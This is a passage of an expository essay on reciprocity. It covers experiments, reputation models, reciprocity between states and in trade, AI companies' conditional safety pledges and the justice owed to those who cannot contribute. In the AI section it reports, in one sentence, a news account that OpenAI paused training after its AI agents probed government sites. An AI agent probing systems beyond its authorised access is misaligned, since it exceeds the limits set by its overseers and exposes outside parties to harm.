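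The experiments may also overstate how well punishment promotes cooperation. *Punishment*, a review of its uses, notes that most studies in which it increased cooperation gave the targets no way to retaliate, and that an analysis of 18 societies found signs that researchers published favourable results more readily. Paying punishers can also reduce cooperation. In an experiment with 950 people, *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), one player decided whether to share $20, and a third player could fine him whether he shared or not. Cooperation fell when punishers received a bonus for fining. Someone who profits from fines has a reason to fine generous players too, so sharing gives less protection against being fined.

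### Favours between equals and unequals

Most of these experiments involve strangers, who are at least nominally equal. The anthropologist David Graeber suggested that people expect favours back only from equals, and that a favour in a hierarchy sets a precedent for more favours in the same direction. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) tested this in six online studies with 599 American adults.

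In the first study, people read about everyday favours, such as buying a colleague's coffee, and used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate what the two characters would expect next time.

| Relationship | The other person will do it | The same person will do it again |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Equal | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Unequal | 3.48 | 5.25 |

In the second study, the generous character's rank made no difference to what people expected. They expected a boss who had paid for the coffee to pay again, and they expected the same of an employee.

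Two further studies used games with bonuses and simulated partners. In the second, a player earned 2 points for receiving a favour, 1 for giving one, and nothing if both players tried to give or both tried to receive. Judging from Chen and Saxe's statistical estimates, after a successful first round players kept the same roles about 76% to 84% of the time with a partner of different rank, and about 53% of the time with an equal.

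Hierarchy thus has a large effect, while the preference for taking turns between equals is slight. When people had no information about rank, they showed no clear preference either way. Saxe suggested to MIT News that following a precedent is easier because nobody has to keep track of turns. On this view, people do the extra work of taking turns to keep a relationship equal. *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, an earlier study by the same researchers, found that people expected others to return favours to signal a wish for equality.

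In their studies, Chen and Saxe asked only about the next favour of the same kind. An employee who never pays for coffee may repay his boss with loyalty or longer hours, but they did not look at such exchanges.

### What the motive adds

Intrinsic reciprocity can make cooperation possible even in the last round of a game. Suppose two players with Rabin's preferences play exactly ten rounds for small stakes. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in the tenth round, so backward induction can't start from certain defection there, and a player who defects in the ninth round could lose the other's cooperation in the tenth. The motive seems weak in most people, because few of Reuben and Suetens's subjects returned cooperation in the last round. But a few intrinsic reciprocators may be enough to sustain cooperation for most of a long game, because Kreps and colleagues showed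 that self-interested players gain by imitating them until near the end.

The motive to reciprocate also makes it credible that a person will refuse a bad offer, including an extortioner's implicit ultimatum. Rabin illustrates this with Chicken, in which each player either dares or yields. If only one dares, that player gets 2X and the other gets 0. If both dare, they crash and each loses 2X. A self-interested player yields to an opponent who is certain to dare. In Rabin's model, yielding to her is worth −1/2 to him because she is treating him unkindly, while daring is worth −2X because the satisfaction of hurting her cancels the insult. He therefore prefers to crash when X is below 1/4. An opponent who knows this can't gain by committing herself to dare, but two players with this motive may also crash.

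Rabin expects the motive to weaken as the stakes rise. He suggests that most people would reject an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, but that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

An agent without the motive may behave exactly the same way for years. With δ at 0.9 and a grim partner, a purely self-interested player cooperates in every round because cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. He defects at once if δ drops below 1/2, or if defecting would earn him more than 21 in a single round. If his partner falls ill and can no longer help or harm him, he stops helping her, however much she has done for him.

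## Reputation and reciprocity in politics

A self-interested man has a reason to keep looking after a sick partner who can give him nothing in return if his neighbours help only those who help others. If he abandons her, people who hear about it may refuse to help him. This is indirect reciprocity, and it allows people to cooperate with partners they may never meet again. Governments and companies rely on it too, because outsiders look at how they have kept their agreements when deciding whether to deal with them.

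### How well known a reputation must be

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population in which players pair up at random each round, and one member of each pair can give up a payoff of c to give the other a benefit of b. Players have a good reputation if they helped the last time they could, and a bad one if they refused. *Discriminators* help everyone except players they know to have a bad reputation. Each discriminator knows the reputations of a fraction q of the other players.

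Suppose everyone except Jonas is a discriminator. If he refuses to help, he saves c. The next time he needs help, there is a chance q that the person who could give it knows about his refusal, so he expects to lose qb. Helping therefore pays only if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

When a politician helps a colleague, he gives up c and the colleague gains b. If c is 1 and b is 3, reputation can sustain this kind of help only if more than a third of the people he meets know what he did. The game also has to last long enough for him to need help later. Nowak and Sigmund showed that the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), where q is the fraction of people who know what he did. With these values, the threshold is 2 rounds if everyone knows, 5 if half do, and 11 if 40% do.

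Two fixed partners playing tit-for-tat in this game can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least c/b. Among strangers, the chance that a new partner knows Jonas's record plays the same role.

Cooperation based on reputation is harder to sustain in large groups. In one set of simulations, about ten people chosen at random saw each act. Strategies willing to help someone with no record made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation also tended to rise and fall, because people who helped indiscriminately could spread by chance among those who helped selectively, and defectors then exploited them.

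People seem to reward a reputation for generosity. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski with 80 Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms in groups of ten. A donor saw how often another student had given to others, and could then give up 2 francs so that the student received 4. Donors knew that the recipient would never be able to repay them, but they gave more often to those who had been generous.

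### Judging a refusal

Image scoring, the method of judging in Nowak and Sigmund's model, counts every refusal to help against the person who refused. If Mira refuses to help a known cheat, her neighbours think less of her, and she may go without help later. She would do better to help the cheat, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes cheats. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

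*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) avoids the dilemma by letting players choose whom to help. Players can pass over defectors in favour of better partners, and cooperation in the model is almost complete. But people can't always choose their partners, and a government can't choose its neighbours.

A different solution is to judge refusals by who was refused. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, compare two rules that do this, simple standing and stern judging, with two that condemn every refusal, scoring and shunning. All four approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing one, but they differ over bad people:

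| Rule | Someone who helps a bad person becomes | Someone who refuses a bad person becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |

In 2004, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule for judging an act by what the donor did and by the previous reputations of donor and recipient. They paired each rule with every way of acting on those reputations, which made 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the *leading eight*, sustain nearly full cooperation and resist any small number of newcomers who act differently.

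*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight rules have in common. Good people help other good people and keep their good reputation by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without penalty, and a bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good one. The rules differ on whether a good person loses her reputation by helping a bad one (two possible answers) and on how to judge a bad person who meets another bad person (four possible answers), which gives eight combinations.

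These rules can tolerate many mistakes, provided that everyone makes the same ones. Under stern judging or simple standing, Glynatsi and colleagues show, a good name is worth exactly one extra benefit, b, in the long run. If the public verdict is wrong with probability μ, helping a good person raises the chance of getting a good name by 1 − 2μ, so it pays when

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b at 3 and c at 1, helping pays until a third of the verdicts are wrong.

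### When observers disagree

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) modelled players who each form their own opinion of the others. Each player saw 90% of the acts he wasn't involved in and misread 5% of what he saw. Under these conditions, most of the "leading eight" strategies were no longer stable.

Suppose Jonas misreads something Mira did and decides that she is bad. The next time she needs help, he refuses. Their neighbours, who think well of her, see this and conclude that he is bad. When one of them later refuses to help him, the others approve, but Jonas thinks the refusal was unprovoked. A single mistake can spread until people's opinions have little to do with how anyone behaved.

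Hilbe and colleagues had each of the eight strategies compete with unconditional cooperators and permanent defectors in a population of 50, where help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Four strategies, including stern judging, made up less than 1% of the population over time. Players who used stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random. A strategy called judging survived half of the time, but its users came to see everyone as bad and never helped. Consistent standing did best, making up 89% of the population. It lets two people with bad reputations redeem themselves by helping each other. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, because disagreements about reputations took so long to clear up.

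Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose a public body whose members pool their observations and announce a single verdict on each person. In their simulations, two members were usually enough. Under stern judging and simple standing, cooperation was highest when the body called someone good only if all its members judged them good. Under scoring and shunning, it was highest when one favourable opinion sufficed. Players who trusted the announcements tended to earn more than those who relied on their own impressions, so others copied them. Among states, though, an observer usually has interests of its own, and a government that dislikes a verdict can dispute the observer's honesty.

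### Specific and diffuse reciprocity between states

Reciprocity appeals to scholars of international relations because governments have no ruler above them to enforce their promises. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, complains that these scholars use the word for several different things. His own definition requires contingency, meaning that each party's conduct depends on what the others did before, and rough equivalence in what the parties give each other. A state that keeps its markets open whatever others do is therefore not practicing reciprocity. A state that demands a naval base for a shipment of grain probably isn't either, because the two are too unequal in value.

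Specific reciprocity, the exchange of equivalent benefits between named partners, suits two governments that can each see what they are getting. A breach is easy to notice, and the injured party knows whom to punish. But governments have to agree on what counts as equivalent, and each is inclined to overvalue its own concessions. The exchange may then stall, or each side may keep retaliating for what it regards as the other's breach. Specific reciprocity is also cumbersome in a large group. Twenty states that bargain in pairs need 190 agreements, and if one state cheats all the others, each victim would rather another took on the burden of punishing it.

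Some harms cannot decently be returned in kind. Keohane mentions the June 1985 hijacking of a TWA airliner by Shiite militants. Many people would have thought it wrong for the United States to seize innocent Shiites in response, even if doing so had produced an agreement.

Under diffuse reciprocity, a state meets a group's standards without asking each member for something in return, and relies on the group to keep functioning. This greatly reduces bargaining, and a government can accept an imbalance this year because it expects the balance to even out over time. However, some states may benefit from the others' restraint and contribute little. Keohane thinks that diffuse reciprocity depends on norms of obligation, though he defines norms broadly enough that even egoists could follow some of them.

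Institutions can reduce both problems. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane asked why governments set up shared principles, rules and procedures in a world without a common authority. When governments agree on what counts as a violation, one can retaliate without appearing to commit a new offence, just as the leading eight norms allow justified refusal. Inspections and published reports make it more likely that others will learn of a breach, and a common source of information keeps governments from forming incompatible records of who committed the first breach.

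Governments are only partly like players in a repeated game. Joanne Gowa, who reviewed Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* in International Organization (1986), objected that states are neither as isolated nor as selfish as his players, and that the theory neglects their domestic politics. A minister who raises a tariff may be responding more to farmers at home than to a foreign government's actions.

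### Do states respond in kind?

In 1980, the political scientist Dina Zinnes pointed out that reciprocity did well in theory and in the laboratory, but that the evidence of governments practising it was mixed (recounted in Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010, *Reciprocity in International Studies*).

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China had responded in kind to one another since the late 1940s. They used events from press reports, in which coders had scored each act of one country toward another on a scale from hostile to friendly. They tested whether one government's recent conduct helped to predict another's next moves, after allowing for the second government's own earlier conduct. They found that the governments did reciprocate, most clearly Washington and Moscow, and that dealings between two of the three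 could affect the third. Each government's past behaviour also strongly predicted what it did next, so routine probably slowed its response. Goldstein and Freeman then simulated different policies and judged that a sustained series of friendly acts would do more to produce cooperation than an isolated gesture.

Press reports that show a pattern of governments matching each other's conduct are better evidence for reciprocity than a few well-chosen crises would be. But such reports miss secret diplomacy, and the pattern doesn't show why governments matched each other.

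War is a harder test of reciprocity because the parties are already trying to hurt each other. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow assessed how well each side in twentieth-century wars followed the rules toward each of its opponents, across nine subjects including chemical weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. A side's conduct tended to match its opponent's, more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification seems to have made democracies more restrained, but by itself it made little difference to other states.

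Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. One plausible reason is that a government decides whether to use gas, while any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian against orders. The enemy then can't tell whether a killing was policy, and accidental defections create the same problem in repeated games. Morrow's comparison can't fully separate reciprocity from a shared cause, since a bitter war may make both armies brutal. But the effect of joint ratification is hard to explain by bitterness alone.

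### Tariffs from 1934 to 2026

Governments have practised reciprocity more in trade than in any other area, partly because they can measure tariffs. Many commercial treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises a partner duties as low as those on any other country's goods. Until 1923 the United States made this promise conditional. If it lowered a duty for France in exchange for a concession, other partners got the lower duty only if they offered an equivalent concession. This strict form of specific reciprocity stopped other countries from benefiting without giving anything in return, but it required new negotiations after every deal.

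After 1923 the United States extended its trade concessions unconditionally. In 1934, after high American tariffs had provoked retaliation and world trade had collapsed, Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. The act let the president cut duties by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, without a vote in Congress on each agreement. Two governments still traded specific cuts, but their other partners also benefited through the most-favoured-nation clause. To limit free riding, American negotiators usually discussed each product with the country that supplied most of it, so the main beneficiary of a cut had to make concessions in return.

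In 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which combined published commitments with limited retaliation. Each government published a schedule of maximum duties, so others could identify a breach by comparing the duty it charged with the maximum it had published. If a government withdrew a concession, those it had harmed could withdraw "substantially equivalent" ones. In 1952, after the United States limited imports of Dutch dairy products, the members authorised the Netherlands to restrict imports of American flour up to a set limit. The World Trade Organization, which took over from GATT in 1995, has arbitrators who set such limits. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can therefore delay the authorisation of retaliation by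 filing an appeal.

Many economists think such retaliation is foolish, because a tariff also burdens consumers in the country that imposes it. Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, made this argument in 1984. Keohane replies that a government may still gain by delaying its own tariff cuts if this leads others to make theirs sooner. The case for reciprocity in trade therefore depends on whether the other government is likely to respond.

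On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs on nearly all trading partners. The rates were based on trade deficits rather than on the duties that each country charged. His officials divided the American deficit in goods with a country by American imports of goods from it, and halved the result. If Americans bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit was 60% of imports and the tariff was 30%. The minimum tariff was 10%, even for countries with which the United States had a surplus.

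These tariffs fit Keohane's definition poorly. The formula did not take into account anything the other government had done. Israel received a 17% tariff the day after it announced that it would remove its remaining duties on American goods. The administration argued that a persistent deficit reveals hidden barriers, such as regulations and currency policy. It may sometimes do so, but trade between two countries can also be unbalanced because of what each produces and wants to buy.

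The tariffs later became contingent on what other countries did. The order allowed the president to lower them for countries that changed their policies and raise them for countries that retaliated, and several governments obtained lower rates by making concessions. But contingency alone does not make an exchange reciprocal, since Press and Dyson's extortioner also responds to what her opponent does. Reciprocity in Keohane's sense also requires that what each side gives be roughly equivalent, and most partners lowered their own barriers while accepting higher American tariffs than before.

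China's response comes closer to the definition. It answered a US tariff of 34% with one of 34%, then matched US increases to 84% and 125%, all within about ten days. This retaliation nearly stopped trade between the two countries, then led to a truce in May, when both governments agreed to cut these tariffs to 10% for 90 days.

The Supreme Court ended the policy in February 2026 for a reason unrelated to reciprocity. It held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the 1977 law on economic emergencies Trump had relied on does not authorise tariffs. Trump responded with a temporary tariff under a different law, which limits such measures to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Under the 1934 act, the president had negotiated with explicit permission from Congress and within set limits, so foreign governments had better reason to expect an agreement to last.

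### Spirals and hard bargaining

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how two governments that want only security can end up in a ruinous arms race. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that the other knows it too, so when the other arms in response, this looks like proof of hostile intentions. Each round of retaliation then confirms both governments' fears.

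In a simplified version of the mathematician Lewis Richardson's arms-race model, misperception can prevent two states from reaching a stable level of arms. Suppose each state keeps 10 units of arms regardless of what the other has, and adds 0.9 units for every unit it thinks the other has. If both estimate accurately, they settle at 100 units each. If both overestimate the other's arms by 25%, each adds 1.125 units for every unit the other actually has, and the race never stops.

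In this model, if each state adds only 0.7 of a unit, the same exaggeration leads to a stable 80 units. Responding a little less than fully, as generous tit-for-tat does, allows for the likelihood that the threat looks larger than it is. Inspections also help by reducing the exaggeration. Crescenzi and colleagues note that Richardson's work also implies that one side can sometimes start a mutual reduction by disarming first, though they add that arms-race models of this kind have limited empirical support. Jervis did not think restraint was always right. It may invite further demands from a government that really wants to expand, and a government in a crisis often cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces.

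James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long shadow of the future can make agreements harder to reach. States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. A long future makes cheating less attractive, but it also means the terms will apply for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose two states each get 1 per round without an agreement. Under any agreement, one gets 4 per round and the other gets 2, and they must agree on which gets the 4. If a state that cheats gets 5 once and ends the agreement, the state with the worse terms will comply only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75. A state that concedes now gets 2 in every round. If it holds out and wins, it gets 1 per round while it waits and 4 per round afterwards, which is better than conceding if δ raised to the number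 of rounds it waits is more than 1/3.

| δ | Longest wait that is better than conceding at once |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds |
| 0.99 | 109 rounds |

At 0.99 the agreement would be very secure, but two stubborn governments might spend a hundred rounds without one.

Fearon's argument undermines the assumption that patient states will cooperate soon, but not the theory of enforcement, since an agreement, once made, is as stable as before. A standard formula can shorten the delay by leaving less to negotiate. In the Kennedy Round of GATT negotiations in the 1960s, the major industrial countries started from a proposal to halve most industrial tariffs, then argued about exceptions. This was still slow, but easier than bargaining over an exchange for each product.

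### Conditional pledges by AI companies

Some AI companies have recently made promises of restraint that depend on their rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). Its restraint then depended on how close the competitor was, regardless of what the competitor had done, so it fell short of reciprocity.

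In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, as Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

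*Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* observes that the party that moves first in such an exchange risks exploitation. Anthropic's risk was probably modest, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down. Neither company has yet slowed down in return for the other doing so. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models later that month, but the Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked this to the conduct of OpenAI's own AI agents. On 29 September both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

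Evaluators with access to training runs could verify what happens inside a company that admits them, if they are free to publish what they find, but they could say little about a company that keeps them out or a secret project abroad. Customers, investors and governments could penalize a company for a breach, though the accord obliges none of them to. A rival's most obvious way to retaliate is to speed up as well. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, that threat is credible for the same reason as the grim strategy's threat, but carrying it out would end the restraint the pledges were meant to secure.

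## Justice between parties of unequal power

Tit-for-tat, retaliatory tariffs and mutual restraint in war work only if each side can help or hurt the other. Some philosophers have thought that justice depends on this condition too. They see justice as a set of restraints that people accept because others accept them, so on their view a person whom nobody needs or fears has no claim to it.

### From rough equality to leaving out the weak

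In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes started from the claim that people are naturally equal. One man may be stronger than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, citing as evidence that everyone is content with his own share of wisdom. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, so everyone has a reason to accept laws if the rest do. He held that nothing is unjust without a common power to enforce those laws. He added that even if people are unequal, they think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to grant those terms.

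David Hume considers justice between parties of unequal power in *Of Justice* (1751). He argues that people have rules of justice because they are useful, and that they are useful only in certain circumstances. If every good were as plentiful as air, or if people cared about others as much as themselves, property would have no point. After a shipwreck, or among ruffians, people can't respect property without endangering themselves. The rules are useful in the ordinary conditions between these extremes, where goods are moderately scarce and people moderately selfish.

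Hume then adds a further condition, using the example of creatures who live among us and can reason but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. Humanity would require us to treat them gently, he writes, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that this condition does not appear in his earlier *Treatise*, and she thinks relations between men and women led him to add it. She also notes that these creatures can obey orders, give things up and resent their position, and lack only the power to do anything about it.

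In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier accepted the consequence for human beings. He took morality to be the constraints that self-interested people would agree to and then keep, even when they could gain by cheating. Such people have no reason to include anyone who brings no benefit to the agreement. Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale" of such a morality.

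The argument has four premises, from which two conclusions follow:

1. People have a reason to accept restraints toward someone only if they gain from that person's help or restraint in return.
2. They can gain in this way only from someone who is able to help or harm them.
3. Some people can do neither.
4. So nobody has a reason to accept restraints toward those people.
5. A person has claims of justice only against those who have a reason, in this sense, to accept restraints toward him or her.
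6. So those people have no claims of justice.

Hobbes would say the third premise is false of almost all adults. The fifth is the most doubtful, because it makes what someone can claim depend on what others stand to gain. A slaveholder may gain nothing by freeing his slaves, but most people would see that as a selfish reason to keep them and would still think the slaves have a claim to freedom.

### Mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality

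The political philosopher Brian Barry called the theory behind this argument *justice as mutual advantage*. It requires that everyone do better under the rules than without them, but those who could manage well without an agreement can hold out for more.

In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described two neighbours who can hear each other play: Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, and Luke prefers the reverse, so Luke suffers more if they fail to agree. Braithwaite calculated that Matthew should play on 27 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 16. John Rawls objected that this division rewards Matthew for being better placed to make threats, which has nothing to do with fairness.

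Barry preferred *justice as impartiality*, which requires rules that nobody, strong or weak, could reasonably reject. Matthew's tolerance of noise gives Luke no good reason to accept fewer evenings.

In a 1991 review of Barry's work, Allan Gibbard argued that Barry had overlooked a possibility in between, which Gibbard found in Rawls. People may want to treat well those who treat them well, as a matter of principle and not only for gain. Such people measure a fair return from a fair starting point, so Matthew could not use his threat, and they keep the terms even when they could safely cheat. This is *justice as reciprocity* in the narrower sense of fair return among people who cooperate. Barry replied that people who return like for like can still leave out anyone with nothing to give, however fair the starting point. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) describes the exchange.

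The two also disagree about the first premise. A reciprocator in Gibbard's sense, like the intrinsic reciprocators in the one-off experiments, returns a favour without expecting anything further, but someone still has to do him the favour first.

### Rawls and bargaining power

Rawls published "Justice as Reciprocity" in 1971, the same year as *A Theory of Justice*. According to *Justice As Reciprocity (I)* (2011), a commentary on the paper, he wanted to contrast his view with utilitarianism and to separate justice from fairness, though he took reciprocity to be common to both. Fairness concerns practices that people can choose to join, such as games and business deals, while justice also covers those they cannot avoid. In both cases, people with no authority over one another should be able to accept the rules without feeling that anyone is taking advantage of them.

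Slavery shows how Rawls's view differs from utilitarianism. To condemn slavery, a utilitarian has to count the slaveholders' gains and show that the slaves' losses outweigh them. Rawls thought the gains should not count at all, because they come from a practice that the slaves could not accept in a fair agreement. At the start of *A Theory of Justice*, he writes that the rights secured by justice "are not subject to political bargaining".

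Rawls removes bargaining power with the *original position*, an imaginary meeting where people choose the principles of a society without knowing their own wealth, talents, strength or place in it. Matthew can't hold out for 27 evenings if he doesn't know whether he is Matthew or Luke, and nobody would risk a rule that lets the strong keep whatever they can seize. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says the situation is fair between moral persons because everyone's relations to each other are symmetrical. By moral persons he means beings who have their own ends and, he assumes, a sense of justice.

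Rawls seems to be a theorist of impartiality, but he also kept a good deal of reciprocity in his theory. He adopted Hume's circumstances of justice, including rough equality, and set aside people who could not take a full part in cooperation. Lister stresses that, for Rawls, even people with a sense of justice will comply only if they believe others will too. Barry concluded that Rawls had combined two incompatible theories.

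### Reciprocity as a virtue

In *Reciprocity* (1986), the philosopher Lawrence Becker treats reciprocity as a virtue, a settled disposition that people ought to have. A person with this virtue returns good for good in proportion to what she has received. She resists harm but does not do harm merely in exchange for it, and she makes up for harm she has done to others. She regards all this as an obligation, so it applies even when she does not expect to deal with the other person again.

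Tit-for-tat copies the other player's move, whereas a proportionate return has to suit the person who gets it. Between unequal parties, an equal return may also be ruinous. One solution is to measure proportion by sacrifice, so that a poor man repays a rich one by giving up something that matters as much to him as the original gift mattered to the giver.

Tit-for-tat also requires retaliation when it can do no good. Suppose that Row defected in the ninth of ten rounds, and Column knows that he will cooperate in the tenth. Tit-for-tat still requires her to defect. On Becker's account she may protect herself or do things that could restore cooperation, but defecting here would do neither and would only hurt Row for having hurt her.

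A player using tit-for-tat never makes amends. Contrite tit-for-tat comes closer, because a player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Row defects by mistake. Column gets 0 instead of 3, then retaliates and gets 5 instead of 3, which leaves her 1 point short. To repair the harm in full, Row would have to give her that point.

Becker's version of reciprocity suits unequal parties better than tit-for-tat because what a person owes depends on what he has received or done, not on whether the other party can punish him. A rich man who has wronged a beggar owes him reparation. But reciprocity alone gives the rich man no duty toward a beggar he has never dealt with, and Becker treats it as one virtue among several.

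### People who cannot contribute

In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan made two objections to justice as reciprocity. One was that a person's basic rights depend on facts about her, such as her needs, and not on what she can do for or to other people. He called this view *subject-centred* justice. In effect, he rejects the fifth premise.

His other objection is that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have organised their cooperation. A man who can't learn to read may contribute as much as anyone in a society without writing, but much less in one that depends on paperwork. A theory that begins with the contributors cannot be used to judge whether it was fair to choose an arrangement that shut him out. Schmidtz (2012) discusses this objection in *The Limits of Reciprocity*. He puts reciprocity at the core of a just society but holds that it, like any other principle, is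 only one element of justice.

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories conflate the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. In these theories, rough equals choose rules for their own dealings, and people with severe disabilities are considered only later, if at all. Nussbaum extends the criticism to Rawls, who measures disadvantage mainly by income, wealth and similar goods, even though a person in a wheelchair may need much more money than others to move around as easily. She also denies that people with severe mental disabilities are always incapable of reciprocity. Someone who can't form a plan of life or grasp a principle of justice may still return affection and respond to how others treat her.

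Contractarians have several replies. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that modern contractarians rely on a purely hypothetical agreement, so infants and comatose patients are not left out just because they can't consent. This is correct, but Gauthier's hypothetical bargainers also want something in return, so the harder problem of people with nothing to offer remains.

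Uncertainty about the future gives stronger parties a reason to be generous. Any healthy worker may have a stroke next year, so he has a selfish interest in a scheme that supports people who have strokes. Samuel Freeman, defending Rawls, suggests using Ronald Dworkin's idea of hypothetical insurance, in which people ask how much cover they would buy without knowing their own risks. But a healthy worker of forty knows that he was not born with a severe disability. He has a selfish reason to insure against that only if we suppose he does not know it, and then the argument depends on the fairness of the starting point rather than on self-interest.

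Disabled people may also matter to others who contribute. Parents might refuse to cooperate with a society that abandoned their disabled child. The child is then protected through the parents, but an orphan with the same disability is not.

Peter Vanderschraaf tries to protect the vulnerable more directly in *Strategic Justice* (2019). Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) describes his theory as defining justice as the principles that rational, self-interested agents would choose to settle partly conflicting interests. Vanderschraaf models mutual aid as a repeated game that includes people who can never help others, and shows that helping them can become a convention among those who are able to help.

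Suppose, for example, that each year every contributor receives help worth 3, gives up 1 to help another contributor, and gives up 1 to help a vulnerable person. The other contributors stop helping anyone who refuses to give either kind of help. A contributor who keeps to the convention nets 1 a year, while one who refuses both gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. The convention holds if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 3, so δ must be at least 2/3. The vulnerable person never has to reward or punish anybody, because the contributors reward and punish each other.

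This undermines the first premise, because people can have a reason to accept restraints toward someone who gives them nothing in return if powerful third parties care how they treat him. But the economist Robert Sugden argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that such a convention is not mutually advantageous, and that on Hume's theory it creates duties of humanity, not of justice. One reason to think so is that if the contributors in the example helped only each other, each would net 2 a year instead of 1, and the arrangement would need a δ of only 1/3. The generous and selfish conventions are both equilibria, but every contributor does better under the selfish one.

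*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, but mutual-advantage theorists cannot provide the guarantee. Eriksson (2024) thinks none of the available replies solves the problem. Many people feel that justice matters most for those who would otherwise die, live in misery or depend on the shifting goodwill of others, and a theory that protects them only if the right convention happens to arise does not meet that concern.

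Lister's solution is to distinguish people who are unable to reciprocate from people who are unwilling. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. A man who could share but refuses fails to recognise others as equals, so they have no duty to share equally with him. A severely disabled woman who can't contribute shows no disrespect, so she keeps her full claim. On this version of reciprocity, justice requires services that let disabled people take part in social life without having to depend on particular individuals.

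Lister would exclude from justice only beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition, with the possible exception of those who once had the capacity or will have it, and holds that we still owe the excluded beings humane treatment. Rawls, more cautiously, called the capacity for a sense of justice sufficient for having claims to justice but left open whether it was necessary. He warned that withholding justice from people who seemed to lack this capacity would put just institutions at risk.

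### Future generations

People who will live three centuries from now can neither reward us nor retaliate against us. Some of them may be far more powerful than we are, but they cannot use that power on us. They therefore fit the third premise better than almost any living person does.

Gauthier's reply was that generations overlap. The old need the cooperation of the middle-aged, who will need that of people now in school, and so on. If one generation used up everything, the next would have little reason to keep to the terms that support the old. This argument works for depleted soil or a public debt, which the next generation will notice. It works less well for waste that stays sealed for three hundred years and then leaks, because every generation until then can leave the problem to its successors without losing anyone's cooperation.

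Becker proposes a less direct kind of reciprocity. We received roads, knowledge and institutions from people we can't benefit, and a fitting return is to give later generations something comparable. This idea is weak when the inheritance was bad, because a generation that received only ruins would owe its successors very little.

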